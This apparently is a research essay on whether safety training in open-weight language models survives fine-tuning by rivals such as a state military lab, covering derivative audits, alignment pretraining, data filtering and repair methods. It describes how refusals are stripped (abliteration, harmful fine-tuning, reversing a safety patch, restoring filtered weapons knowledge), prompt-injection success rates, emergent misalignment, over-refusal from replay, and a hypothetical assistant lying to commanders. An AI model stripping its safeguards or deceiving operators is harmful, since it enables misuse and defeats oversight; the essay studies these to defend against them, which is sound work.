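The average fall of 4.9 points in the first row is misleading, because one of the eight "derivatives" is Meta's own pretrained Llama 3.2 1B. That model isn't a fine-tune of the chat version, and it never had the safety training that the others are supposed to have lost.

| Model | Purpose | Fall in Safety | Difference in weights from the chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
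| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta's pretrained version | 17.47 | 18.3% |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using content-safety data | 14.16 | 18.3% |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | 5.65 | 1.3% |
| code-instruct | Writing code | 3.05 | 18.3% |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | 1.98 | 3.8% |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | 1.92 | 3.4% |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Calling software functions | 1.09 | 0.9% |
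| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions step by step | −6.19 | 2.4% |

The eight falls average 4.9, from a total of 39.13. Without the pretrained model, the other seven average 3.1, from a total of 21.66. Excluding it shrinks the fall in Cyber even more, from 4.8 to 0.6.

The last column shows how far Han and Takahashi found one layer's weights had moved from the chat version, as a share of their original size. The pretrained model differs by 18.3%, and so do Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, while no other model differs by more than 3.8%. The makers of those two models most likely started from the pretrained version. If so, the two models had no safety training to lose and should be left out of the average. The remaining five models have an average fall of 0.9 points.

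If that is right, more of the apparent loss in this group came from people choosing the version without safety training than from fine-tuning that weakened the training. Aegis-SFT-DPO also shows how much safety a recipient gives up by choosing that version. Although its maker used a content-safety dataset, it scored only about 3 points above the pretrained version and 14 below Meta's chat model.

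The pretrained model provides a baseline, which the comparison of DeepSeek's derivative with Llama 3.3 lacks. It scored about 38 on Safety without any safety training, and the chat version scored 55.8, so Meta's safety training added about 17.5 points. An average loss of 3.1 points is about 18% of that gain, and 0.9 points is about 5%.

There is strong reason not to take such small losses at face value, because Abliterated lost only 1.92 points even though its maker edited the weights specifically to remove refusals. An "uncensored" derivative of Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.76 points safer than the original. Either these attempts to remove refusals largely failed or the test does not reliably detect missing refusals.

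The way the models were tested may account for part of these results. Every model received standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests, which could have raised the scores of models that no longer reliably refused without them. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed only 22.4% of the time. When a derivative of Qwen3.5 27B answered one harmful request with a string of punctuation marks, the judges counted it as compliance. Differences of one or two points between models therefore mean very little, though a fall of 13 points probably reflects a real loss of safety.

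### Ordinary makers, and the larger models

Vikhr-Instruct is the only Llama derivative in the 1B group that became safer. It improved on both Safety and Cyber while accepting almost as many harmless requests as the original, so it hadn't simply started refusing everything. Its maker's description doesn't mention safety. A Qwen derivative trained to use software tools gained far more, 18.47 points, but its Excess score fell by 29.65, which means much of its apparent safety came from refusing harmless requests. Without that model, the small Qwen group's average safety score falls by 5.2 points instead of rising by 0.7.

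The Llama 3.1 8B group's average safety gain also depends on one model, which Nvidia built to recognise unsafe content and which scored 11.89 points safer than the original. The other three models' safety scores fell by 2.1 points on average.

The models most relevant to what an indifferent rival would inherit are those with an ordinary purpose and no mention of safety in their descriptions. The audit contains six, excluding models whose makers trained them on harmful data. Instruct-v2-FC, code-instruct and Vikhr-Instruct are in the table above. The other three are programming models, one from each of the other groups, and they lost 13.45, 13.27 and 4.12 points. Five of the six became less safe, and the six lost an average of 5.6 points. The original models had scored between 55 and 64.6. The average loss is close to the 6.9 points that DeepSeek's derivative lost on AirBench, though the two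 scales differ.

A recipient indifferent to safety seems to keep a good part of a model's refusals, but which part is hard to predict. Two programming models lost more than 13 points, and two others lost 3 or 4. This evidence comes mostly from small models. Twelve of the audit's 20 derivatives have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the largest have 27 billion, far smaller than anything a state would choose for its most important systems. If safety wears away faster in larger models, as Ji and colleagues found in their experiments, these results are too optimistic.

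Neither Zhou's comparison nor the audit addressed the harder question of whether honesty or acceptance of correction survives in models built on others' weights. Neither included a model trained on military records, so the best evidence on the effect of such training is still EdgeRunner's model, which refused almost as often as the original after military fine-tuning. Zhou's test of prompt injection, in which someone tries to make a model abandon its operator's instructions, is the closest either study comes to measuring a disposition. An army would want its assistant to keep to its standing orders whoever is typing, but direct attempts by the user worked about twice as often on DeepSeek's derivative (33.67%) as on the original Llama (15.80%). Attempts hidden in other material that the model had to read worked 58.18% of the time on both.

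## Whether safety built in during pretraining lasts longer

Fine-tuning can weaken the safety that developers add in post-training, so several research groups have tried to build it into pretraining instead. If Ji and colleagues are right that further fine-tuning tends to push a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, safety learned at that stage should be harder to lose.

Safety pretraining could also make a rival's model safer when the rival downloads only the pretrained version of a model, as the ChatBIT team did, because that version would already have had some safety training.

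### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Language models learn to predict web text, which includes a lot of writing about machines that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. A model later told that it is an AI assistant may predict that an AI assistant behaves like the ones in its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI.

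They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own goals. The misaligned option always has a practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The scenarios therefore measure dispositions, which few of the fine-tuning studies do.

The researchers had language models write thousands of documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. The other 1,503 scenarios had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the effect spread. For comparison, they trained one model with documents about AI behaving badly and another on data with most text about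 AI removed.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% shows almost no preference. The added documents gave the model a strong preference for the aligned action, including in scenarios they did not cover.

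The team then gave all four models the same post-training, with over two million example conversations followed by training on preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the safety examples in the post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxic content. Also training the ordinary model against deception and power-seeking might have closed some of the gap.

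Developers can use this method without restarting training. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit. When the team added them only in the last 1%, the post-trained model came within two percentage points of the one trained on them throughout. The documents cost about $500 per billion tokens to generate. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

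Tice and colleagues tested whether the effect would last by fine-tuning the finished models on 1.86 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of misaligned choices hardly changed. This is encouraging, since that dataset is far larger than the hypothetical navy's 40,000 convoy orders. But the models trained without the added documents also kept the rates they had reached in post-training. The test therefore shows that these preferences can survive a lot of harmless fine-tuning, but not that pretraining made them more durable.

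Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI gave no useful protection against emergent misalignment. All the models became broadly misaligned after researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. An army that trained its assistant on falsified reports could not count on this kind of pretraining to keep it honest.

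In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that values taught through documents faded quickly. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on questions and answers on the same subject. The first scored 76.8% on a test of compassion and the second 40.4%. After further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, which is not a significant difference.

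Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the values they trained into their model faded because it had already been instruction-tuned, whereas Tice's team started with pretrained models. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion in another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, which started from a pretrained Llama. The amount of text may matter more. Their documents contained about 5 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of the smallest amount that Tice's team used.

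### Rewriting unsafe documents

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues focused on refusals. They built SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, by changing how its pretraining data treats harmful subjects.

The researchers used classifiers to score web pages for harm from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining why the subject is sensitive. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. From the worst pages, scored 4 or 5, the researchers made dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and gets a polite refusal with reasons. They also turned these refusals into moral lessons written like ordinary educational web pages.

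After pretraining, each model got the same instruction and safety training, and almost all then refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on grade-school maths problems.

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance rate after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
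| With refusals also added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons also added | 20.0% |

This is better evidence of durability than Tice's fine-tuning test, because the models looked about equally safe before the same harmless training and differed in safety only after it. The second row also shows that a model doesn't become safer just because its training data contains nothing harmful. Maini and colleagues think such a model never learns how to respond to harmful material.

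They reduced the rate further, to 8.4%, by scattering warning tags through unsafe text during pretraining. The tags are meant to work with SafeBeam, a way of generating text. The program running the model keeps several possible continuations of an answer, estimates how likely each is to lead to a warning tag, and discards the worst half. Adding the tags only in post-training was much less effective, with a rate of about 30% after the maths problems.

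The 8.4% figure is too optimistic for an open-weight release. SafeBeam is part of the program that runs the model, not the weights, so a recipient who generates text in the usual way doesn't get its protection. For a rival, the 20.0% that Maini's team achieved without tags is probably a better guide.

Safety pretraining had little effect on SafeLM's general ability. SafeLM averaged 42.9% on nine standard tests, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on ordinary web text. It did worse on some of them, scoring 4.7% rather than 7.0% on maths and 33.3% rather than 35.2% on trivia. However, the ordinary model solved only 7% of the grade-school maths problems, so these results don't establish how much the method would harm a model that is good at maths.

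Timing also affects how much safety survives. For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained more models of the same size. They used only safe text at first and introduced SafeLM's methods at different points. Without SafeBeam, safety survived maths training best when the methods began about 20% of the way through pretraining. The researchers suspect that a model needs some general knowledge before it can learn about safety more than superficially, but they have not tested this.

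### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that never learned how to make a biological weapon can't explain how to make one, even if it doesn't refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to models with 6.9 billion parameters by removing documents about dangerous biology from the pretraining data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although Casper and colleagues note that it also removed many harmless documents. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the lead author reports no notable loss of general knowledge.

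The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. The models improved but remained well below a model trained on unfiltered data. By comparison, a deliberate attack usually removes safety added in post-training within a few dozen steps. Filtering is harder to undo because the attacker has to teach the model the subject, rather than just make it willing to share what it already knows.

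Teaching it takes little computing power. Tice and colleagues used models of the same size and put the cost of training one on about 550 billion tokens at around $35,000. At that rate, training on 300 million tokens would cost about $20. Casper and colleagues estimate that such attacks may cost tens of dollars and take minutes, but they are unsure how hard it would be to obtain suitable text.

An attacker can also put the information in the prompt. O'Brien's team found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included the answer, for example in a scientific paper. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of forbidden subjects, helped against this. But circuit breaking is a form of post-training, and fine-tuning could undo it.

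Filtering doesn't always work even without an attack. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they think the result may depend on the details of the filtering. They conclude that filtering gives lasting protection when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes toxic text or examples of bad behaviour. SafeLM's results fit that conclusion, since the model trained only on the safest pages did worse than the one trained on ordinary web text.

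A model may also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using a small model and an invented world of drugs and their effects. They removed every text that answered questions about which drug would cause a given harm, but kept the texts that listed each drug's side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of the harmful questions, apparently by reversing what it had learned about side effects. When they removed the side-effect texts too, the model answered almost none, but its accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. A developer that filtered out chemistry or explosives would face the same tradeoff, because industry and medicine need much of the same knowledge.

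Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering and trained models to be bad at a subject during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on text the developer wants to keep:

θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)

Here η is the size of the step and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. After every 50 ordinary steps, the researchers added one step in the opposite direction on medical text they had filtered out:

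θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

This step makes the model worse at predicting medical text, and c sets the strength of the effect. The researchers then measured how much medical text a model with about a billion parameters had to be trained on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, and the model with the extra steps needed 2.09 million. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, raised the requirement only to 0.15 million.

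These numbers are far smaller than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien's models withstood. The difference partly reflects how the two studies measured recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, without learning much medicine, whereas O'Brien's team tested knowledge of biological threats. Still, even the stronger method failed after further training on about a ten-thousandth as much text as was used in pretraining.

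### When the developer loses control

Li and Tang's team also proposed a way for a model to check its own writing. During pretraining, they divided each document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier inserted a label of safe or unsafe after each passage, and an unsafe label ended the text. A model trained on such documents learns to label what it has just written and stop if it is harmful. This addresses the weakness of refusals that depend on an answer's first few words, because the model can still stop after a harmful beginning.

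Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens prepared this way. It kept most of its safety in their fine-tuning tests as long as the developer controlled both the fine-tuning and the use of the model. The developer mixed about 30 of its own safety examples into the customer's data and began each answer with a marker that prompted the model to give a verdict. The researchers then removed both measures to imitate an open release.

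| Fine-tuning data | Harmful compliance, developer in control | Harmful compliance, recipient in control |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful requests and answers | 7% | 79.5% |

The first row is closest to the case of an indifferent recipient. Such a laboratory would probably not add the safety examples or the marker, because it would have no particular reason to know that the model depended on them. Its model would then carry out about a fifth of harmful requests, even though the laboratory had not tried to remove the refusals.

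The second row shows that SafeLM did no better against deliberate attack, which a hostile recipient could carry out. In the same study, it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning, and with more than 60% even when SafeBeam was running. Pretraining can make refusals less likely to disappear by accident, but a military laboratory can still remove them on purpose.

### Training weights to resist tampering

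Other researchers try to make the finished weights resist fine-tuning. One approach is to simulate an attacker during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how quickly its safeguards fail, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would make less progress.

Papers proposing defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other groups attack them. One reason is that developers train against a narrow range of attacks, so an attacker can get past the defence by changing method or settings. More durable defences tend to make the model noticeably less knowledgeable or fluent, which would also make a rival state less likely to choose it.

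### What a state laboratory could put back

A state laboratory could restore missing knowledge more easily than almost any other recipient. A weapons institute has classified reports that no developer has filtered, specialists who can choose what to teach, and enough computing power to train on far more than 300 million tokens. It could also connect the model to its own document archive without changing the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of AI safety research, notes that models can acquire missing capabilities through such retrieval tools.

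Retrieval may not make up for everything a filtered model lacks. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether this also holds for large models. A filtered model might therefore do worse at complicated weapons research even with the right documents. This would probably mean some delay and expense for a state, but filtering is a more serious obstacle for a small group that has neither the documents nor the experts.

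Leaving knowledge out of the training data also does little to prevent loss of control. A model that knows nothing about pathogens can still lie to its operators about whether a supply ship has fuel. Rival states share an interest in keeping the part of safety that prevents this, which is a learned disposition. Of the methods tested here, only training on documents about well-behaved AI directly targeted that disposition.

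A state laboratory could overwrite a disposition too. If a developer can change a model's choices with half a billion tokens of cheap synthetic text at the end of pretraining, a laboratory with the weights can probably use the same technique to change them again. But the laboratory has a motive to restore filtered knowledge of weapons and little motive to make an assistant deceive the state's own commanders. Filtering therefore has to withstand deliberate attempts to reverse it, while a disposition mainly has to survive accidental changes.

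Accidents are still a serious danger, because a laboratory will notice missing knowledge sooner than lost honesty. An engineer who asks about a nerve agent can see at once that the model doesn't know the answer, but a model that has begun to distort its reports may give answers that look as good as before. The disposition that Tice's team taught survived quizzes and programming exercises, but nobody has tested it against years of military records or rewards that a model can earn by cheating.

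The models pretrained for these studies are also much smaller than the ones a state would want. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the Llama derivative that a PLA laboratory probably asked to run. The ready-made Llama model that Brazilek and Tidmarsh fine-tuned was only slightly larger, with 8 billion. There is some reason to expect pretraining methods to work better in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi's extra steps multiplied the amount of medical text needed to undo filtering by three in their smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, and by twenty in their largest. Ji and colleagues found that larger models reverted more strongly towards their pretraining. But larger models may be better at inferring what a filter removed, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models would need more extensive filtering.

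## How a willing recipient can keep or restore safety

Only the original developer can change how a model was pretrained, but a rival that downloads a safety-trained model and wants to keep it safe can protect its refusals during fine-tuning or repair them afterwards. Repair can require little data because fine-tuning on harmless data seems to leave the model's ability to recognise harmful requests intact. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, a few safety examples were enough to restore lost refusals.

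### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

Companies often put a safety prompt, a standing instruction to answer safely, in front of every user's message. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that it backfires to include the same prompt in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on grade-school maths problems and then sent it 400 harmful requests.

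| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Harmful compliance rate | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.39% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.51% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.00% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. It complied with 27.00% of harmful requests when the prompt was present in both training and use, and 4.50% when it was present only in use. The researchers suspect that a model learns to comply in the format of its training data and that an unfamiliar prompt partly disrupts this habit, but they say they don't understand the effect well. If they are right, putting a safety warning at the top of each of the navy's 40,000 convoy orders would train the assistant to associate such warnings with compliance.

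Mixing refusals into the training data also gives some protection. With 2,483 refusals added, the model refused nearly all requests similar in style to those in the added examples. Lyu and colleagues then wrote 100 requests that began like a maths problem and ended by asking for a social media post encouraging something dangerous, such as drunk driving. Despite the added refusals, a model trained and used with the safety prompt complied with 12% of these. The rate was 4% when they left the prompt out of training and added it only in use.

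Leaving out the prompt takes almost no effort, but the protection isn't in the weights. If the laboratory passes its fine-tuned model to a contractor who uses a different prompt, the model will behave more like the one in the first row of the table.

### Replaying earlier lessons

Continual learning is the study of how to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated safety as the old task. They trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on maths, film reviews or Python programming. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests when the new task was maths, 6.2% when it was film reviews and 46.4% when it was Python. With dark experience replay (DER), a continual-learning method, the rate was at most 0.7% for all three.

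DER stores some harmful requests before fine-tuning, along with the scores that the safe model gives to possible next words when it refuses them. It then minimises

L = (loss on the new task) + λ × (average of ‖f(x) − z‖² over the stored requests)

Here x is a stored request, z is the safe model's scores, f(x) is the changing model's scores, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero when the scores match and grows with the square of the gap between them. Stored scores hold more information than stored refusals because they record how much higher "I cannot" scored than "Sure". The second term therefore penalizes a model that still refuses, but by a smaller margin than before.

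Some other continual-learning methods did worse. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety, rather than changes to the model's answers. After maths training, a model protected this way complied with 44.8% of harmful requests. A second replay method was slightly safer than DER, but its accuracy on film reviews was 8 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. DER lowered accuracy by between 1 and 3 points on each task.

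When the researchers replaced 30% of the maths examples with harmful ones, DER also kept harmful compliance to 4.8%, compared with 84.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. That would help a laboratory that can't check everything in its archives. DER needs few stored examples. With 10% harmful data, cutting them from 250 to 50 raised harmful compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5%. A recipient can compute the scores from the model it downloaded, so the developer only needs to supply a good set of requests, which most releases leave out.

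The main drawback is excessive caution. In the test with 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the ordinary model refused 1.3%. These refusals would be a bigger problem for an army than for most users.

The formula allows stored answers other than refusals. The navy could store cases in which the original model admitted a mistake or reported an empty fuel tank, and penalise any drift from those answers. Alssum and colleagues tested only refusals, so we don't know whether replay would preserve honesty. A recipient that cares more about truthful reports than about refusals has good reason to test this.

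### Adding a correction afterwards

A laboratory may receive a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. As *TRACE* (2026) explains, many repairs work because changes made to the same original model can be added together. If θ is the original weights, T the change made by fine-tuning and S a change that strengthens safety, the repaired model is θ + T + S. Once someone has made S for an original model, anyone can add it to any number of that model's derivatives. The addition is only approximate, since T and S may interfere with each other.

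To make such a correction, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, deliberately damage a copy of a safe model by fine-tuning it on 320 harmful examples. They then train a low-rank adapter that makes the damaged copy respond to harmful requests as the original did. They keep the adapter only in the 70% of layers that react most to harmful text compared with harmless text. To use it on a new derivative, an engineer adjusts one correction strength per layer, using 64 harmful and 64 ordinary examples.

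In tests on 20 derivatives of five Qwen, GLM and Llama models, the average harmful compliance rate was 32.21% before fine-tuning, 39.91% after it and 28.44% with the correction. Accuracy on the new tasks hardly changed, at 90.06% without the correction and 90.12% with it. The safety benefit ranged from 4.4 percentage points for Llama 3 8B to 21.5 for the smallest Qwen.

A starting rate of 32% is surprisingly high for safety-trained models, and may be partly due to the program that judged the answers. When a different model judged a sample from Qwen2.5-7B, it counted 56 harmful answers before fine-tuning, 80 after it and 11 with the correction, out of 2,400. Both judges rank the three versions in the same order, but their estimates of how much harm there was to repair differ greatly. The models were fine-tuned on tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, so accuracy on them wouldn't show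 whether a model had begun to refuse reasonable requests.

Han and Takahashi did measure such side effects. They carried out their audit of public derivatives partly to test a patch that needs no training at all. They run the original chat model on harmful and harmless prompts, average its internal state at the end of each kind, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that separates the two. The patch then changes a weight matrix W by

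ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

This multiplies the component of a layer's output along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. For the small models, λ is 0.2, so that component grows by a fifth. Finding v for a small model takes one GPU a minute or two.

The table shows the average change in points when they added the patch to the derivatives. Higher is better in every column.

| Original model | Safety | Resisting cyber misuse | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
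|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

All four groups became safer but also accepted fewer harmless requests. The side effects were worst in the largest models, which are the closest to what a state would use. The safety gains are also less certain than they look, because for the small models, using a single judging model instead of the majority of three could turn the measured gain into a loss.

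The averages also hide some failures. Three models got worse on the average of the four scores, including Vikhr-Instruct, the Llama derivative that had become safer without any patch. Part of the problem was that the researchers' harmless prompts included innocent requests that looked suspicious. When they used ordinary instructions instead, Vikhr-Instruct's acceptance of harmless requests rose by 1.2 points instead of falling by 4.8.

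Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, use a similar patch on public models for medicine, law and finance. They restrict it to the part of each layer most active on harmful prompts, and report a negligible change in refusals of harmless requests. They also tested a simpler, unrestricted version on a medical Llama, where an automated jailbreak worked 31% of the time before patching. The rate fell to 4% when the patch used a direction taken from the original chat model, but only to 25% when the direction came from the medical model itself. A laboratory that expects to repair its model later should therefore keep a copy of the original.

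### Learning from a small, safe teacher

Replay and corrections both need a safe version of the recipient's own model. A laboratory that started from a pretrained model may not have one, so it would have to bring safety in from elsewhere.

A recipient that tries to restore safety by training its model to copy a safer model's refusals can make it much less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training three open-weight chat models on about 28,000 answers that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to harmful prompts in ten languages. Jailbreaks then worked more often on all three, although the rise for Llama was small enough to be chance. For Gemma, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%. All three models also got worse at maths, by 5 to 8 points. The researchers attribute part of the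 damage to o1-mini's careful, partly helpful answers to borderline questions. Removing those answers from the training data reduced or reversed the loss of safety, but not the loss in maths.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, had more success by letting the student write the answers. Their teacher was SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety built into its pretraining. The student answers a prompt, and at each word the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training minimises

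L = average over the student's answers of Σ D(pₗ‖qₗ), summed over word positions l

Here pₗ is the student's probability distribution over the next word and qₗ is the teacher's, both given what the student has written so far. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Qi's team also used to compare chat and pretrained models. It is large when the student gives high probability to words that are unlikely under the teacher's distribution. Suppose the student is halfway through a harmful answer and gives a harmful next word a probability of 0.6 and a safe one 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. D is then about 1.15. If the student's probabilities change to 0.1 and 0.9, D falls to about 0.02.

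A safe teacher rarely begins a harmful answer, so a student that copies the teacher's answers doesn't learn to recover once it has begun one. When the student writes its own answers, the teacher corrects its mistakes where they occur. The team also trained the student on ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness, and gave the teacher's corrections 70% of the weight.

They then fine-tuned each student on grade-school maths and compared it with a copy that had received only ordinary safety training. General ability is the average score on four standard tests taken before the maths training.

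| Student | Source of safety | Harmful compliance, before and after maths | Rise in points | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Ordinary training | 2.58% → 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Small teacher | 0.16% → 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary training | 0.55% → 18.74% | 18.19 | 51.29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Small teacher | 1.70% → 11.57% | 9.87 | 51.10% |
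| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary training | 0.47% → 16.66% | 16.19 | 52.08% |
| Llama 3 8B | Small teacher | 0.44% → 11.86% | 11.42 | 54.51% |

The teacher averaged only 27.42% on the ability tests after the same safety post-training as the students, so the students gained some of its safety without its low ability. Both parts of the method mattered. Harmful compliance ended at 15.47% for a student trained on teacher-written answers and 15.82% for one corrected by a teacher with only ordinary safety training.

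The benefit was smaller for larger students. The teacher cut the rise in harmful compliance by 57% for the smallest student, 46% for the next and 29% for the largest. The change of model family may partly explain this decline. SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one unit and Llama splits it into "ammon" and "ium", so the researchers had to align the two models' text before comparing probabilities. When they skipped that step for the 3B student, it ended up less safe than with ordinary training. Three students are too few to show whether a teacher this small could help a model a hundred times its size.

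Shang and colleagues used the same method to transfer safety from the text-only teacher to a model that also reads images. After further training, that model's harmful compliance rose to 8.82%, compared with 33.26% for a model given ordinary safety training. They also used one of the models from which O'Brien's team had filtered dangerous biology as a teacher for a 7-billion-parameter student. The student lost much of that knowledge and didn't recover it during maths training, but its general ability ended 5.5 points below that of a student treated with a standard unlearning method.

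A recipient may not need a separate teacher. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with a safety prompt added. The student learns to behave the same way without the prompt, which moves the protection into the weights. *PolicyAlign* (2026) does the same with a written safety policy. Shang's team points out that the student can't become safer than the prompted copy, so the method suits a model that already follows safety instructions well.

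### Publishing the teacher instead of a frontier model

A developer that wants rivals to have safer AI could therefore publish a small teacher model, safety data and corrections, and keep its frontier model private. SafeLM answered 27% of questions correctly on a four-choice exam where guessing gets 25%, so it would give a rival's army almost no new capability. The United States similarly shared its nuclear locks without sharing warheads.

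A correction has to match the recipient's model, but anyone who has that model's weights can make one. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights, for example, and Han and Takahashi have already made a patch for Qwen. An American laboratory could make patches for the Chinese models that PLA contractors use, without releasing any weights of its own.

Published data looks more promising than methods that strengthen refusals for instilling the dispositions that rivals have most reason to share. Tice's team used documents about well-behaved AI, which were cheap to make and worked even when added late in pretraining. A rival would probably have to use them while pretraining its own model, since values taught to a finished model may fade.

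These materials can lead a rival that values safety somewhat to keep it or add it. In the earlier example, a rival with V at 5 and P at 2 gave up the safety because repairing it cost 4. If published corrections cut the repair cost M to 1, the rival keeps the safety, since 5 > 2 + 1. If a published teacher and data cut the cost of adding safety from scratch, D, from 10 to 2, the same rival would make its own model safe without downloading anyone's frontier model (5 > 2 + 2). But over-refusal raises P, which could easily cancel the saving for a military user.

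All of this depends on the recipient's cooperation.

| Method | What the recipient has to do | How it can avoid the method |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt only in use | Keep the prompt out of training and in front of every request | Delete the prompt |
| DER | Store safety examples and the safe model's scores, and train on them alongside its own data | Train without them |
| SafeGene | Get a correction for the same architecture and tune its strength | Detach it |
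| Patch from Han and Takahashi | Get a patch for the same original model and test for over-refusal | Detach it or reverse it |
| Small teacher | Run the teacher alongside its own model during training, with suitable prompts | Never run the teacher |

A recipient that changes its mind can also remove these protections. When at least 20% of the later training data was harmful, Shang's distilled student complied with harmful requests about as often as one with ordinary safety training. Han and Takahashi warn that reversing the sign of their patch could weaken refusals, and they recommend releasing such patches in stages, after a review for misuse. These precautions might slow down a careless hobbyist, but a state laboratory can compute the same direction itself from any chat model it has downloaded.

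## What else a release gives away, and its effect on the race

A strong open-weight model gives a rival much more new ability than a small teacher model or a safety patch would, and the rival keeps that ability even if the safety training is lost. Everyone else can get the same files, and the developer can't take them back. Releasing the model is justified only if the safety a rival inherits outweighs these drawbacks.

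### Ability that outlasts safety

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous ability a model's refusals conceal. They tested five Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion, with and without their safeguards. Their measure was a product:

effective dangerous capability = (accuracy on a knowledge test) × (harmful compliance rate)

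The biology knowledge test used harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects that also matter for making weapons. The compliance rate came from 283 openly dangerous requests. The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's scores with and without its safeguards.

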